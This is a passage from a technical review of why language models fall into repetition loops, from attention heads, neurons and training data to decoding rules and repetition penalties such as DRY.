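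These results may be compatible. Doan and colleagues interrupted loops that were already under way, while the blog post reported counts of repeated tokens within short windows after ordinary prompts. A model that has lost its induction heads may repeat words it has just seen, even if it is worse at copying whole sentences. Either way, the evidence doesn't support the simple claim that induction heads cause loops and removing them cures the problem. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made a similar claim in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, but one of them withdrew the preprint in December 2025.

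### Repetition neurons and features

Besides attention, a transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position separately. Researchers call the network's units neurons.

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that become more active during loops. They generated 1,000 repetitive texts with each of four models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters and marked where the repetition began. They then measured how much each neuron's average activation changed from the 30 tokens before that point to the 30 tokens after it. A few neurons had noticeably larger increases than the rest, and their activation kept growing as the loop continued. Most of these neurons were in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle of the network.

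This difference is only a correlation, so Hiraoka and Inui tested whether the neurons cause repetition by switching off the top ones at the start of a loop. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. The reduction was larger than from switching off random neurons, but most of the loops remained.

They also forced the neurons to be more active in texts that had not looped. In one text about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence and then began to repeat sentences from before the intervention. This fits the idea that the neurons promote copying. But activating random neurons also produced many loops, so disturbing the network can also cause a loop.

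Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and repetition neurons then make the model repeat it. Their evidence is that removing both impaired pattern recognition more than removing either alone. But they tested this on the classification tasks, and the heads and neurons could produce the same result by contributing separately. Hiraoka and Inui found that the heads and neurons peaked in partly the same layers in Gemma 2B, but they saw no strong match in Pythia or Llama.

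When Doan and colleagues removed 250 repetition neurons from the last layers of Llama 3.1 8B, repetition fell by up to 40%, but translation quality dropped by as much as 12 BLEU points. Removing 250 from the middle layers also reduced repetition, and translation quality fell by less than one point.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, worked with features instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning. Yao and colleagues amplified one feature at a time in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and labelled it a repetition feature if the output became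 repetitive enough. Many of these features related to names, times or mathematics.

The researchers' repetition score is based on how often individual words recur, so normal text also scores above zero. On questions that ask for lists, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.28. Amplifying all the repetition features in layer 24 raised the score to 0.62, while amplifying an equal number of other features gave 0.29. The researchers had chosen the repetition features because amplifying them caused repetition, so this contrast is less impressive than it looks.

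Switching the features off is a better test, and it lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.19. On ordinary questions, where there was less repetition to remove, the score fell only from 0.19 to 0.17. The features therefore contribute to repeated words in normal output, but how many full loops they account for can't be determined from the score.

### The same loop from two prompts

Mahaut and Franzon suspected that more than one mechanism causes loops. They had Pythia 1.4B continue 16,000 sentence openings under greedy decoding, and 82% of the continuations became repetitive. They kept these "natural" loops and built a second set of prompts that contained only the repeated passage, written out twice. Both sets led to the same looping text.

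The model's confidence was high from the start in the natural loops, but with the copied prompts it began low and jumped once the context held two copies. This gap is partly due to the experiment's design, since the copied prompts left out the opening text that had made the passage likely.

Mahaut and Franzon compared the heads by training a mapping from each head's output to token probabilities, then checking whether the head favoured the token that continued the loop or the most likely alternative. With copied prompts, a few heads strongly favoured the loop token, and others increasingly favoured the alternative. In natural loops, many heads each slightly favoured the loop token, and none clearly favoured the alternative. Two heads were active in both settings, but in natural loops they peaked only at the second repetition.

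A natural loop may start because the passage is likely in its context, and then continue through copying once there are enough copies to match. If so, removing copying heads would suppress an established loop more than its first repetition. However, Mahaut and Franzon didn't switch any heads off, so their evidence for separate mechanisms is correlational.

When the prompt already held several copies of the text, top-p sampling also changed the wording of natural loops more than that of copied ones. In one example, a line advertising a film download kept repeating after a copied prompt even when the program sampled from the full distribution, while the natural version broke out of the loop at that setting.

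### Attention on the repeated tail

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, studied long outputs and concluded that some heads lock onto a short, repeated stretch at the end of the context. Part of their argument is mathematical. Many current models encode position in such a way that the attention score $s_{t,i}$ between positions t and i depends on the distance t − i and on the query and key. If the text repeats every P tokens, the queries and keys nearly repeat too, which gives

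$$s_{t,i}\approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

The attention pattern of one pass therefore recurs in the next. This helps explain why an established loop is stable, but it assumes the loop already exists. The direct evidence for locked attention is a handful of maps from selected heads in four layers, which show narrow stripes of high weight during loops. We can't tell from these maps whether the stripes cause the loop or result from it.

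During generation, a program stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. LoopGuard checks for low variety, high compressibility and long runs of very confident predictions. When these signs persist, it deletes the repeated tail from the cache and keeps the start of the prompt, a sparse sample of older text and some recent tokens.

The test prompts were built to cause loops. One set asked for a structured list of every person, place and organisation in a long, messy news transcript, and models listed the "U.S. Air Force Academy" endlessly. With greedy decoding, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B looped on all of these prompts. LoopGuard reduced the rates to 1.3% and 1.7%, respectively.

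Pruning the cache all the time, without waiting for signs of a loop, still left 79.8% of outputs looping, so a smaller cache alone is not enough. LoopGuard's result is what self-reinforcement predicts, because the next copy depends on the earlier copies that LoopGuard deletes. But LoopGuard also removes some of the other context, and the comparisons didn't include deleting the same amount of other text at the same moment. The experiment shows that the cached text sustains the loop, but not which attention heads use it.

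### Changing a single neuron

Ablating heads and clearing the cache both happen while the model runs. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* instead reports permanent changes to the weights of four models in Google's Gemma 4 family. The researchers asked the models for long factual lists, such as all 88 constellations, and sampled responses at the default settings.

They distinguish tight loops, in which the model repeats a short phrase word for word, from soft loops, in which the list continues but its entries become the same. For example, the smallest model, E2B, listed 47 constellations, mostly correctly, and then gave "Volans" for every number from 48 to 88.

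To find candidates, the researchers estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the next token in a loop. They tried edits on one set of prompts and random seeds, then tested the chosen edits on new seeds and six new prompts, four of which were paraphrases of earlier ones.

| Model | Edit | Loops while choosing the edit (of 128) | Loops in the new test (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
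| E2B | 1 neuron reversed | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed, 1 amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons removed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons removed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B | 3 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

Reversing one neuron in E2B removed every loop on the original prompts. In the new test, the same edit fixed five loops and introduced three, so its success was largely specific to the prompts used to find the neuron. The two-neuron version did better on loops, but more answers reached the length limit and the lists covered less of what the prompts asked for.

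The result for E4B is the most convincing. Removing three of its 430,080 neurons worked better than all five random edits of the same size and type, with reasoning mode on or off. The edit to the 31B model also worked better than the random ones with reasoning on, where most of its loops occurred. The chosen edit did no better than random ones in the 26B model, which sends each token through a few of many small networks called experts. The tests used only six new prompts, so even the good results may not carry over to other tasks.

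A weight edit that beats random edits is causal evidence that the chosen neurons affect loops, but it doesn't show that the loop originates there. In E2B, the strongest effect on the loop token came from layers 13 to 15, but the most effective edit was in layers 10 and 12. Removing the three highest-ranked neurons in layer 10 still left 4 loops out of 128, which suggests that other neurons could keep the loop going. The rankings also changed from one loop to another, even for the same prompt. In E4B, the top 100 neurons for two such loops overlapped by only about 10%.

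## Where the tendency to repeat comes from

Copying explains how a loop continues once the context contains a repeated phrase, but not why a network trained on human text, which almost never loops, copies far past the point where a person would stop. Researchers have traced this tendency to language itself, to repetition in the training data, to the individual network, and to steps in a task that the model never learned properly.

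### Words that many other words lead to

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) attribute repetition to language itself. They treat text as a Markov chain, in which each word depends only on the word before it. Under greedy decoding, a given word is then always followed by the same next word. Since the vocabulary is finite, the text must either end or return to a word it has already used, after which it repeats the same sequence forever.

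Sampling allows several successors, so a loop becomes a matter of chance. Let $B_{ij}$ be the probability that word j follows word i. Multiplying the matrix B by itself k times gives the probabilities of getting from one word to another in k steps, and the diagonal of the result gives the probabilities of getting back to the same word. Fu and colleagues use this to define an average repetition probability:

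$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\mathrm{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The exponent is 2k because a loop of k words has to occur twice to count as repetition. R falls as ζn grows.

They then derive an upper limit on R that rises with a word's inflow, the sum of its probabilities after every possible preceding word:

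$$\text{inflow}(j)=\sum_i P(j\mid i)$$

"Of" has a high inflow because many words, such as "consists", "capable" and "pair", are very likely to be followed by it. Inflow differs from frequency because it counts a rare preceding word as much as a common one. Fu and colleagues argue that high-inflow words cause loops because text so easily returns to them.

To test this, they merged high-inflow pairs into single vocabulary entries, so that "involved in" became one token. In text generated by a model trained on Wikitext-103, the share of words in repeated snippets was 29% with merging and 32% to 37% with top-p sampling. Human raters scored the two almost the same for repetition, at 3.40 and 3.38. One sample from the merged model contained nearly identical sentences about a battalion being sent to Operation Iraqi Freedom in January, March and April 1971.

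Fu and colleagues extend their result to real language models by assuming that the models differ from a Markov chain only by small random deviations that average to zero, but self-reinforcement violates this assumption.

A later experiment also provides evidence against inflow as a cause. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) measured repetition as the share of word pairs in a text that had already occurred in it. For an ordinary GPT-2 trained on Wikitext-103, the share was 47.1% under greedy decoding. Merging all high-inflow pairs reduced it to 41.9%. Merging only those that also recurred within a training sentence reduced it to 43.6%, though this affected about a quarter as many words. Merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs raised the share to 52.4%. The modest benefit therefore came from removing repetition in the training data rather than from lowering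 inflow.

### Repetition in the training text

Li and colleagues attribute the tendency to repetition in the training data. They sorted the text in each of five collections, including encyclopedia articles, court documents and scientific papers, by its share of repeated word pairs. They then split each collection into six parts with the same number of words and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training text. But the parts may also have differed in subject and style, so this is only a correlation.

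In their second experiment, they changed the training by hiding repeated phrases from the network's attention with a probability of 60%, so the network had to predict the next word without seeing them. A control version hid an equal number of random words.

| Training on Wikitext-103 | Repeated word pairs in greedy output | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
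| Repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |

The rate for human text was 3.6%. Hiding repeated words also greatly reduced repetition in models trained on court documents and web pages, which is strong evidence that loops depend on something the network learns from repeated words. However, the training text was the same in all three versions. The network still had to predict every repeated word, but without access to the earlier copies, so the experiment removed the opportunity to learn copying more than it removed repetition from the data.

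The higher perplexity reflects the loss of useful copying. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs and found that about half served a grammatical purpose, a quarter were specific to the passage's topic, and a quarter were stock phrases such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrence from a trained model, only the topic words became noticeably less probable, because the model could predict the other pairs without it.

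Li and colleagues also argue that other training remedies work because they penalise repetition in the data, but their evidence for this is weaker. One of these remedies, ScaleGrad, trains the model to favour words that have not yet appeared in the context. Applying it only to repeated words reduced the share of repeated pairs from 47.1% to 17.5%, but applying it to an equal number of random words from the context still reduced the share to 23.0%, about four fifths of the improvement.

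Later training data also affects repetition. The base model Llama 2 7B had a repetition rate of 47.8%, which fell to 15.1% after instruction tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with little repetition. Tuning on instructions built from Wikitext-103, which had nearly twice Alpaca's repetition rate, raised it to 54.1%. The two sets also differ in other ways, but the result shows that instruction tuning does not always reduce repetition. Increasing model size alone did not eliminate it either. In the OPT family of base models, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

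### The same text, different networks

If the training text alone determined how much a model repeats, models of the same size trained on the same text should repeat to a similar degree. Vera Zúñiga tested this in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, which covers 17 existing models. Each run started from two random tokens and repeatedly added the most probable next token, with the model given only the latest two tokens at each step. Vera Zúñiga then counted how many of 96 runs ended with a single token repeating.

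For Pythia-410M, 45.8% of runs ended this way, against 1.0% for Mamba-370M. Both models learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Mamba uses a recurrent design without attention, but this may not explain the difference, because transformers can also differ greatly from one another. GPT-Neo 125M, a transformer from the same laboratory as Pythia and also trained on the Pile, had a rate of 5.2%, compared with 43.2% for Pythia-160M.

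Both models' runs often ended on the newline token. This happened in 59.4% of runs with GPT-Neo 2.7B, more often than with Pythia-160M. But GPT-Neo nearly always moved on to a different token, while Pythia kept producing newlines forever. One possible explanation is that the training text determines which token a run reaches, and some unidentified property of the network determines whether the model keeps repeating it.

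Vera Zúñiga also tested the inflow theory on 13 of the models and found that runs ended on common tokens, whatever their inflow. The most frequent endpoint was in the top tenth for inflow in 12 of the models, but common tokens tend to have high inflow. Compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, the typical endpoint ranked only at the 32nd percentile for inflow.

The test's two-token window leaves almost nothing to copy, so it can't measure the copying that sustains long loops. With a 16-token window, the rate fell to zero in four of six models, and adding a nine-token prompt also changed the results greatly. The models also differ in tokenizer, training schedule and data order, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. It does show that the corpus and the number of parameters don't fully determine this behaviour, which is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that changing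 the training changes the output.

The Pythia family also includes versions trained on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The deduplicated 410M model had a rate of 42.7%, hardly lower than the original's. But training went through much of the smaller collection twice, which restored some of the repetition that deduplication had removed.

### Mistakes before the loop

Training a model only on real text may cause exposure bias, where an early mistake leaves the model with a context unlike those it was trained on, which leads to more mistakes. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, looked for such mistakes in GPT-2. When they gave it 50 tokens of real text and used greedy decoding, it fell into a loop 93% of the time.

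They then compared 50 of the generated passages, cut off just before the loop, with the real continuations. Without knowing which was which, they identified the generated one in 78% of the pairs, since it was often less informative or less coherent. So the text had usually gone wrong before it began to repeat, as exposure bias predicts. But mistakes alone can't explain the loops, because pure sampling from GPT-2 produces plenty of nonsense and almost never loops.

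### Hard steps and easy restatements

Loops became a prominent problem again with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token span at least 20 times.

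Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses. It was trained on solutions written by a larger model, QwQ-32B, which looped in only 4%. If the smaller model had learned the larger one's probabilities perfectly, it would loop no more often, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51% of responses) than on easy ones (13%).

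One problem was about arranging the letters A to L into six two-letter words. The model counted the arrangements correctly, then kept restating that each word is a sorted pair. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the same text up to the start of the final loop, it made progress and didn't loop, even with greedy decoding.

Their Proposition 3.1 explains how a student can end up restating things when its teacher usually moves on. Suppose there are n equally common situations, each with its own correct next step. In all of them, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and restates something already known with probability p. If the student can't tell the situations apart, it will learn the average over all of them:

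$$P(\text{restate})=p,\qquad P(\text{each forward step})=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher takes the right step 70% of the time and restates 30% of the time. The student cannot tell the right step from the other four, so it gives each of the five a probability of 0.14. The restatement, at 0.3, is therefore its most probable output. Greedy decoding picks the restatement, and the same probabilities then apply at the next step, so the student repeats itself again. With p = 0.3, this happens whenever n is at least 3. Sampling from the student would produce restatements no more often than the teacher does, so the loop requires both greedy decoding and the student's failure to distinguish the steps.

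Pipis and colleagues tested this by training an 85-million-parameter transformer to find its way through a small network of paths. From a start node, the route led to a junction with five branches, only one of which reached the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The model learned every move except the choice of branch. Under greedy decoding, it mostly shuttled between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, although a random branch would have been right 20% of the time. When the branches were shorter, the model learned which one to take and stopped looping.

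A higher temperature got the model out of its loops but didn't help it learn the right branch. In a version where the example walks also included wrong branches, the model averaged 67.4 steps at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would have needed 24.6.

### Small errors that persist

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues changed the example walks so that each took one of the five branches at random, followed it to its end, and returned to the start if that branch was wrong. The correct probability for each branch is then 0.2, and the model's probabilities were close, with errors of around 0.05.

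These small errors persisted from one visit to the next. The model's top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same wrong branch. The model took its most frequent branch about 12 times on average and solved only 44% of the tests. At temperatures above 0, accuracy rose to about 99%, because even slight randomness outweighs such small biases.

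Pipis and colleagues attribute the model's tendency to keep choosing the same branch to what the network learned, rather than to self-reinforcement from earlier visits recorded in the context. The model's second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes it. Changing the example walks to favour unvisited branches eliminated the repeated visits.

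They saw a similar pattern in a real solution by OpenThinker3-1.5B. While counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. The toy task shows that both mechanisms can cause loops, but a few examples can't show how often either one causes them in real reasoning models. In a real solution, it is hard even to list the possible next steps, let alone measure their probabilities.

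### Statement loops and number loops

*Circular Reasoning*, by Duan, Pang and colleagues, distinguishes loops of whole statements from loops of digits. Their test set, LoopBench, has 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as computing square roots to many decimal places and solving logic puzzles. The table shows the share of responses with each kind of loop.

| Model | Number loops | Statement loops |
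|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Number loops occur in base models, assistants and reasoning models. They often begin with legitimate repetition, such as the zeros in 0.0000, which fills the recent context and makes another zero more likely. Statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models, which learn from solutions full of rechecking and starting over. Before the model starts repeating a statement exactly, it uses words such as "But" and "Wait" more often and rephrases the same few ideas.

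Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Separating the two kinds of loop removes much of the disagreement. Statement loops become less common with size in both families in the table, as imperfect learning predicts. In Qwen3, number loops become more common with size, which hides the decline in statement loops when the two are added together. Not every result fits, since the distilled 8-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had a statement-loop rate of 6.3%, lower than that of Qwen3-8B.

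*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts a response as looping if the model keeps returning to a partial solution it has already rejected, even if the wording differs. Under greedy decoding, 83% of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model's failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems looped, compared with 52% for the 7-billion-parameter model. With top-p sampling, the rates were still 48% and 38%, which suggests that randomness changes the wording more easily than the line of reasoning.

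### Repeating when the facts run out

A model can also restate a known fact when it has no new one to add. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, call this a fallback behaviour. They asked models for lists longer than the true answer, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, and labelled each item as correct, made up or repeated.

Within the Pythia family, small models mostly repeated earlier items, while larger models invented more. Pythia-6.9B changed in the same way during training, with an early version mainly repeating itself and later versions inventing more. Instruction-tuned models also tended to repeat less and invent more than their base versions, although Llama 3 70B more often stopped early or changed the subject. When the prompt no longer asked for 25 items, the average number of repeated items still fell from 16.4 in small Pythia models to 9.7 in large ones,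 while the average number of invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

Proposition 3.1 suggests that a model may repeat items because, when it doesn't know the next one, its probability is spread over many candidates, while an item already in the list remains easy to produce. It also suggests that greater knowledge could lead to confident fabrication, if a larger model concentrates more probability on one plausible wrong answer. Ivgi and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

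They also found that a single answer usually goes from correct items to invented ones and then to repeats. Part of this pattern was inevitable, because an item can't be a repeat the first time it appears. The researchers' comparison didn't account for this, since it used random shuffles of the labels, which include impossible orders such as a repeat in first place.

Less repetition doesn't necessarily mean better answers. Raising the temperature of Pythia-12B reduced repeats but also led to more invented items and fewer correct ones.

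### Which explanations are compatible

The data and network explanations complement each other. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurs and how reliably the same token follows it each time. These two quantities largely determined whether the models formed induction heads, which copy earlier text. Repetition in the training text thus leads these heads to form, and the network's design and training affect how strongly they act.

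Training data can also create self-reinforcement directly. In the branching-path task, Pipis and colleagues replaced one in 1,000 training examples with a walk that went back and forth endlessly between the start and the junction. The model behaved normally at first, but once it had begun to loop, the probability of another jump back rose towards 1. In a model trained without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

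Imperfect learning explains why a model repeats something the first time. When the next step is hard, restating earlier text becomes the most probable choice, and copying then makes the repetition harder to stop. This explanation fits the evidence from reasoning models well, but it explains little about number loops, where the first repetitions come from the task itself. High inflow fails as an explanation because its apparent effects disappear once researchers control for repetition or word frequency.

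### Evidence from current models

The Gemini and Claude models that Duan and colleagues tested looped 5% of the time on LoopBench, whose tasks are designed to cause looping, but never on ordinary AIME problems. Those models date from 2025, and public evidence about newer ones is mostly anecdotal. In a 2026 post on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had written "are" about a thousand times while reasoning. Someone replied that this was a known issue that had also occurred with DeepSeek and Codex models.

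Large open models still loop. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, the two larger Gemma 4 models often failed to finish a list of television episodes within 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, while the two smaller ones always finished. Some of these failures were not exact loops, because the model was still correcting itself when it reached the limit. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred models whose training included a stage to prevent loops at all six sizes, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters.

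A finished model can have a low rate of repetition because later training reduced it, even if the underlying tendency was strong. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that 15.7% of a small reasoning model's responses looped before post-training and 15.0% after instruction tuning. Preference training reduced the rate to 4.3%, and reinforcement learning to 0.36%.

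## Why loops do not end, and what breaks them

A loop ends when the decoding rule picks a token other than the one that continues it. Self-reinforcement makes this less likely with each copy, but even when the continuing token has a probability of 95%, the other tokens share the remaining 5%. How long the loop lasts depends on how often the decoding rule picks one of them.

### The chance of another copy

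While a model stays in a loop, its context is known in advance. It consists of the original text, a number of complete copies and part of the next one. As in the tests of self-reinforcement, researchers can therefore write out the copies and read off the probability of every further step. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, use this to calculate how long a loop will survive. Let $s_{n,l}$ be the probability that the decoding rule picks the l-th token of an L-token loop when n copies are already in the context. The chance of completing one more copy is

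$$Q_n=\prod_{l=1}^{L}s_{n,l}$$

and the chance that a loop with k copies goes on for at least m more is

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies})=\prod_{n=k}^{k+m-1}Q_n$$

In a ten-token loop where every token has a probability of 0.95, pure sampling produces another copy with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and ten more copies with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, the same loop is locked, meaning it is certain to continue. The loop token alone passes the 90% threshold at each step, so the rule, which is meant to remove implausible tokens, also removes every token that could end the loop.

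The condition for a lock depends on the decoding rule. In the table, q is the model's probability for the loop token and r is its probability for the most likely other token.

| Decoding rule | No rival is left when |
|---|---|
| Pure sampling | never |
| Greedy decoding | q > r |
| Top-p, with p above 0.5 | q ≥ p |
| Min-p, which drops tokens below a fraction β of the top probability | r < βq |

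Suppose q is 0.8 and r is 0.05. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps some rivals, but min-p with β = 0.1 drops every token with probability below 0.08 and leaves only the loop token. The whole loop locks only if the loop token is the only one left at every position, since a single position with a rival gives the loop a chance to end.

The effect of temperature depends on when the program applies it. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, truncates first by default, so temperature can't bring back a token that top-p has removed. The Transformers library applies temperature first. A temperature of 0.7 then sharpens the distribution before top-p truncates it, so a loop token with a probability of 0.823 is enough for a lock at p = 0.9. At a temperature of 1.5, the token needs a probability of at least 0.964.

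Chen and Wang tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 150 passages, mostly Wikipedia sentences, repeated up to 200 times. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 left 71% to 100% of the passages locked through the last ten copies, depending on the model, while pure sampling left none locked.

Removing the lock doesn't necessarily end the loop. When the researchers asked Qwen3 4B for lists, tables and similar output, 59 of 360 responses looped until the length limit under the recommended settings. Sampling at temperature 0.6 without truncation makes a lock impossible, but 53 responses still looped to the limit. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number fell from 54 to 40. The chance of escape was too small to matter within 3,000 tokens. After 200 copies, Qwen3 8B typically had about a 1 in 6,300 chance of leaving the loop per copy, even under pure sampling.

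At temperature 1 without truncation, the counts fell to 24 for Qwen3 4B and zero for Llama. But the share of Llama's responses containing at least 90% of the requested items also fell, from 53% to 23%.

### Loops in lists, tables and JSON

These tests also show how often small open models loop in ordinary use. Chen and Wang gave five models 24 prompts for structured output, such as tables, logs, dialogue and JSON, using recommended or typical sampling settings. They counted a loop when a sequence of at least four tokens repeated at least five times in a row and the repeats filled at least 60 tokens.

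Phi-4-mini looped in 34% of its responses, Qwen3 8B in 25%, Qwen3 4B in 21%, Llama 3.1 8B in 16% and Gemma 2 9B in 1%. Loops were much rarer in prose. On 12 writing prompts, Qwen3 4B never looped and Llama 3.1 8B looped in 7% of responses. Structured text normally repeats labels and punctuation, which may give the model more to copy, although the prompts also differed in other ways.

A larger and newer model, Qwen3.6 35B, looped in 4.5% of responses to a separate, mixed set of prompts, compared with 15.6% for Qwen3 4B. These rates depend heavily on the prompts. In one set of results, three prompts accounted for more than half of the loops that remained after the researchers added a penalty.

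### Fixed and growing penalties

The usual remedy is to lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any such token, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each time it has appeared.

Subtracting d from the loop token's score lowers its log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), by at most d. Under top-p, the token therefore remains the only candidate whenever

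$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-d\ \ge\ \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For p = 0.9, penalties of 1, 2 and 3 raise the probability needed for a lock from 0.9 to 0.961, 0.985 and 0.9945. These penalties help early in a loop, but self-reinforcement can push the probability past any of these thresholds. After 200 copies, the typical loop token had a probability of 0.9975 (log-odds of 6) in the least affected of the eleven models. A presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of passages locked in ten of the models.

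A penalty that keeps growing will eventually exceed the loop token's lead. Chen and Wang prove that the loop then ends with probability 1 under top-p, as long as tokens that have not yet appeared keep at least some fixed share of the model's probability. Their guarantee depends on this condition because the penalty also applies to other tokens that have appeared, and lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

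A frequency penalty counted over the whole context grows with each copy of the loop, but programs often count only recent tokens. llama.cpp counts the last 64 by default. In a 16-token loop, a token that occurs once per copy appears four times in that window, so a penalty of 0.5 per occurrence never exceeds 2. In ten of the models, this penalty left 56% to 99% of passages locked when it used the 64-token window. When it used the full context, no passages stayed locked through the last ten copies.

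The longer count has a drawback, because it also penalises every comma and label that the format needs. With a frequency penalty of 0.1 over 4,096 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B produced 43% of the requested items, down from 66%. Qwen3 4B improved from 34% to 40%, partly because so many of its responses had been getting stuck in loops.

### Penalties that multiply

Many programs use a multiplicative penalty instead. For a token that has already appeared, it changes the score u to

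$$u'=\begin{cases}u/\theta & \text{if } u\ge 0\\ u\,\theta & \text{if } u<0\end{cases}$$

where θ is a setting above 1. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, points out that this depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the penalty. With θ = 1.3, a score of 10 drops by 2.3. If the model's scores all happened to be 9.5 lower, the same token would have a score of 0.5 and drop by only 0.12.

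To test how much this matters, Hollows ran five models twice, adding 5 to every score in one run and subtracting 5 in the other. With θ = 1.3, 58% to 96% of the greedily chosen tokens differed between the runs. Most of these differences followed from an earlier one, since texts rarely match again once they diverge. Still, a presence penalty produced no differences.

The damage to structured text is easier to judge. When Qwen2.5-Coder 7B generated JSON for 200 real-world specifications, 97% of its outputs were valid without a penalty, 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3. A closing brace with a score of 20 loses 4.6 points at θ = 1.3, so greedy decoding may replace it with a token that the model considered almost a hundred times less likely. At θ = 1.1 the brace loses only 1.8 points, so the replacement can be at most about six times less likely.

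Hollows also tried converting the scores to log-probabilities before applying the penalty, which removes the arbitrary zero point. JSON validity at θ = 1.3 returned to 97%, but the penalty was weaker. On six of seven models, no setting up to θ = 10 reduced repetition as much as the original method did at 1.3.

A mild penalty can still help. In Chen and Wang's tests on Qwen3 4B, a penalty of θ = 1.1 over 4,096 tokens raised the share of requested items from 34% to 53% and the share of valid JSON from 27% to 51%, but 22 of 360 responses still looped until they reached the limit.

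### Blocking repeated phrases

N-gram blocking prevents the program from generating any sequence of n tokens twice. This stops verbatim loops, but it also prevents the program from repeating a name, formula or quotation of n or more tokens when it needs to. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) reports that blocking repeated four-token sequences reduced Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the school math problems of GSM8K from 92.1% to 81.2%. A multiplicative penalty reduced it to 88.4%.

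Weidmann and colleagues propose a softer rule called DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", which several programs for running open models already include. It penalises a token only if the token would extend a sequence that has occurred before. If the current text matches an earlier passage for M tokens, DRY subtracts the following from the token that came next in that passage:

$$d=0.8\times 1.75^{M-2}\qquad (M\ge 2)$$

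With the default values, after "I love oranges. I love", the last two tokens match the beginning, so "oranges" gets a penalty of 0.8. After one more copy, the match is six tokens long and the penalty is 7.5. Another copy raises it to 70. Tokens that don't continue an earlier sequence keep their original scores.

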